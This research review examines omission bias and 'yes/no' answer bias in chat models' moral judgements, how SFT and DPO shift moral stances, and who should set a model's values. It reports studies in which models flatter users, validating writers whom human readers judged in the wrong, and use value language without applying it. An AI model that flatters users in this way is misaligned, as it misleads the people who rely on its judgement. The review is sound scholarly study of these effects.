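These results confirm that omission bias is common in chat models, but its size varies widely. Random answers would be "no" to both versions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both equally often, so the difference between the first two columns is more informative than the first alone. That difference is very large for GPT-4o mini and small for Llama 3.1 70B, while Gemini leans towards action. The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30% on the selected scenarios but only 17% on a random sample of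 all the valid ones, because the selection favoured difficult cases. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so their study does not show whether models are more biased than humans.

In OMIT, inaction always corresponds to "no", so a model that prefers the word "no" scores as having omission bias even if it has no preference for inaction. A preference for inaction also need not be a mistake. Many moral theories distinguish between causing an outcome and allowing it, so a person could believe both that they shouldn't order the deer's death and that they have no duty to prevent it.

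Asking models to reason before answering, or to state a moral principle first, reduced omission bias on average. These prompts also increased the share of "yes" answers to both versions, so a bias towards "yes" replaced some of the omission bias. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it increased omission bias.

### When "no" is only a word

Moral verdicts can change with details that have no moral meaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

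Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects from moral stance in ten models, using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma set a greater benefit against a moral rule. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the greater benefit when "yes" is the answer that supports it, and p₋ the probability when "no" supports it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋,

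where z estimates the model's stance and b its attraction to "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). If p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.9, for example, z is 0.2 and b is −0.6. The model slightly favours the greater benefit but is strongly drawn to "no".

Changing the order of the options splits b further, into a bias towards the word and a bias towards its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall effect, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which the word "no" accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed no reliable preference for rejecting a proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no overall yes–no effect but a clear preference for approving proposals (+0.42), which the ordinary comparison could not detect.

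The models' moral stances were much more stable when they rated each option on a numerical scale. Huang's results therefore suggest that the "no" bias Cheung, Maier and Lieder observed may have had little to do with morality, and that not every newer model has it. A study of DPO needs to separate word choice from stance at both the SFT and DPO checkpoints, because preference training could change either.

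### Moral judgements before and after DPO

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO checkpoints on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the reasons in each answer as consequentialist (concerned with outcomes) or deontological (concerned with duties and rules). The score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones.

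| Model | Score after SFT | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 |

After DPO, the three larger models gave more deontological reasons, while the smallest gave more consequentialist ones. Yet all four chose to save the larger group more often, which is usually considered a consequentialist choice. The rate rose from 59% to 65% for OLMo 2 13B, from 80% to 88% for Tülu 3 and from 50% to 62% for Instella. The classification may explain part of this apparent conflict, since it counts equal treatment of all lives as a deontological reason, and models that gave this reason more often also tended to save more people.

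The increase might not reflect a new moral view either. Instella chose at chance level after SFT, so DPO may have made it better at following the task. Samway and colleagues repeated a question up to ten times when a model refused or used the wrong format. This produced comparable answers, but prevented the test from detecting a growing reluctance to choose.

DPO had only a small effect in a test of whether models act on their own moral judgements. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a hospital administrator called Dana who can save three jobs, including her own, by falsifying waiting times. The model judges which option Dana should choose and, in a separate conversation, chooses as Dana. A control version removes the incentive.

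Before DPO, with the incentive removed, Olmo 3 7B's probability of choosing the rule-breaking option was 2.1 percentage points higher when it acted than when it judged. After DPO, the difference was 3.3 points. In Tülu 3, the difference grew by 1.7 points during DPO. The additional effect of the incentive did not grow during DPO in Olmo 3. These shifts are statistically reliable but tiny, and they don't suggest that DPO made the models more cautious, although the test did not measure omission bias.

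The same study shows that the training recipe matters more than the name of the method. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B started from the same base model and both went through SFT and DPO. The incentive widened the gap between judgement and action by 2.8 points in Meta's model but by only 0.1 in Tülu 3, whose SFT checkpoint already showed no detectable effect.

For everyday conflicts, the largest changes came before preference training. Yang and colleagues tested models on questions about personal problems, including Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Their score averages four measures of how often a model validates the writer's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the writer's assumptions.

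| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

DPO raised Olmo 3's score by 4 points and slightly lowered Tülu 3's. SmolLM3 was trained with a related preference method. The base models were scored only on their coherent answers, so part of the increase during SFT could come from scoring a different set of questions.

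The choice of SFT data can also have a large effect on moral reasoning. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports a score of 71.9% on an English moral reasoning test after SFT on coding examples, compared with 46.4% after SFT on general helpfulness examples, with no change in preference training.

DPO can still change moral judgements. In *Histoires Morales* (2025), which uses short French stories with a moral and an immoral action, DPO on 84 examples was enough to shift which action a model assigned the higher probability. With 840 examples, the model favoured moral or immoral actions almost every time, depending on which the researchers had labelled as chosen. As with immigration and abortion, pairs that consistently contrast two positions have a far stronger effect than ordinary preference data.

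Moral foundations theory describes morality in terms of concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Studies based on it provide less evidence about DPO. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differ from one another and from a representative American sample, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. The study did not compare training stages. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and chat models from seven families and found that the internal representations of these concerns form during pretraining. Later training selectively strengthened or weakened them, with effects that varied between families.

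No published study appears to isolate the effect of online DPO on moral questions. The closest is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own ratings of moral arguments. Training made the model more decisive but easier to sway. Online DPO with a judge that rewards firm moral answers might have a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

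### Caution, a moral view or a tone of concern

If a model's moral answers change during DPO, the reason may be that labellers rewarded caution, a particular moral view, or answers that merely sounded concerned. Rewording the deer question can help distinguish these explanations. The third question in the table, which is not in OMIT, is worded so that "yes" leaves things as they are.

| What the training rewarded | Friend is waiting: "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" | Friend is about to act: "Will you stop your friend?" | Friend is about to act: "Will you let your friend go ahead?" |
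|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, in the sense of not intervening | No | No | Yes |
| The view that suffering should end | Yes | No | Yes |
| The view that killing the deer is wrong | No | Yes | No |
| The word "no" | No | No | No |
| A tone of concern | Same verdict as before, in gentler words | Same verdict as before, in gentler words | Same verdict as before, in gentler words |

Even a slight preference among labellers could produce these patterns. If the reference model answers the first two questions at random, and labellers prefer the answer recommending inaction 55% of the time, DPO's ideal model at β = 0.1 would recommend inaction 88% of the time on each question. It would answer "no" to both about 78% of the time, up from 25% before training. If labellers instead preferred ending the deer's suffering by the same margin, the ideal model would answer "no" to both only about 10% of the time.

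Tone is harder to isolate because concern for the user can influence the verdict. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that eight chat models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers to personal questions, compared with 22% for human advisers. The models used indirect language in 87% of their answers, compared with 20% for the advisers. When Reddit readers had blamed the writer of a post, the models sided with the writer 42% of the time on average. The paper also found that preference datasets reward this kind of behaviour.

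A later version of the benchmark tests for this by retelling the same conflict from the other person's point of view. A model that judges consistently should blame the same person both times, whereas one that tends to reassure the user may tell each person that they did nothing wrong. This reassurance could look like a bias towards answering "no", since "no" is the reassuring answer to both "Am I in the wrong for helping?" and "Am I in the wrong for not helping?"

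*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that raters reward answers that mention human rights and universal values, so models may learn to use this language without applying the principles behind it. Samway and colleagues found that reasons and choices moved in different directions, which is compatible with this argument but doesn't prove it. The Olmo 3 values study gives another reason for caution, because most of the change it found during DPO came from fewer refusals.

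The evidence best supports tone as an explanation for how chat models discuss personal conflicts, although most of that tone appears during SFT. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right for omission bias. Lee and colleagues did not study training stages, but researchers could give their scenarios and the third question to Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints.

### Who should decide a model's moral views

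Developers often tilt a chat model's moral views on purpose, and some tilts are easy to defend. A model that was neutral about cruelty or fraud would be worse than one that opposed them. Developers can't avoid moral choices by leaving moral questions out of the training data, because a base model already has a mixture of views. A company that publishes the values it wants its model to follow at least gives critics something definite to challenge.

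This defence is weaker for disputed questions such as assisted suicide. Developers don't recruit labellers to represent the public on moral questions, and labellers may not know that their choices, amplified by DPO, could influence advice to millions of people. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Cheung, Maier and Lieder warn that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

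Replacing labellers' intuitions with a written list of values would not fully solve the problem. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* notes that companies largely settle such lists through internal discussion. Its experiments also show that the effects of training on a value are hard to predict. The researchers trained models on 49 values separately, using 4,000 preference pairs per value in the DPO version, and measured the effect on a wider set of 66. Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (rank correlation 0.05). Measures based on the models' internal activations did better (0.45) but still left much of the effect unexplained. Even a developer with a clear public mandate to promote one value could therefore change others by accident.

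Shifts in a model's moral judgements matter more if the model influences its users' morality. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people became more deontological after talking to a model programmed with deontological principles and more utilitarian after talking to a utilitarian one. The experiment measured these effects immediately after conversations with models built to hold a strong position, so it doesn't show that the weaker leanings of ordinary chat models have the same influence.

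The argument for intended values gives little support to omission bias or a preference for the word "no". A developer might reasonably want a model to be cautious about irreversible harm, since it has little information about the person asking. But inaction can also allow irreversible harm, as when the friend is about to kill the deer, so a model that recommends inaction in both versions does not consistently prevent it. If the model's answer depends only on the word "no", it doesn't reflect a moral view that anyone could have chosen or approved.
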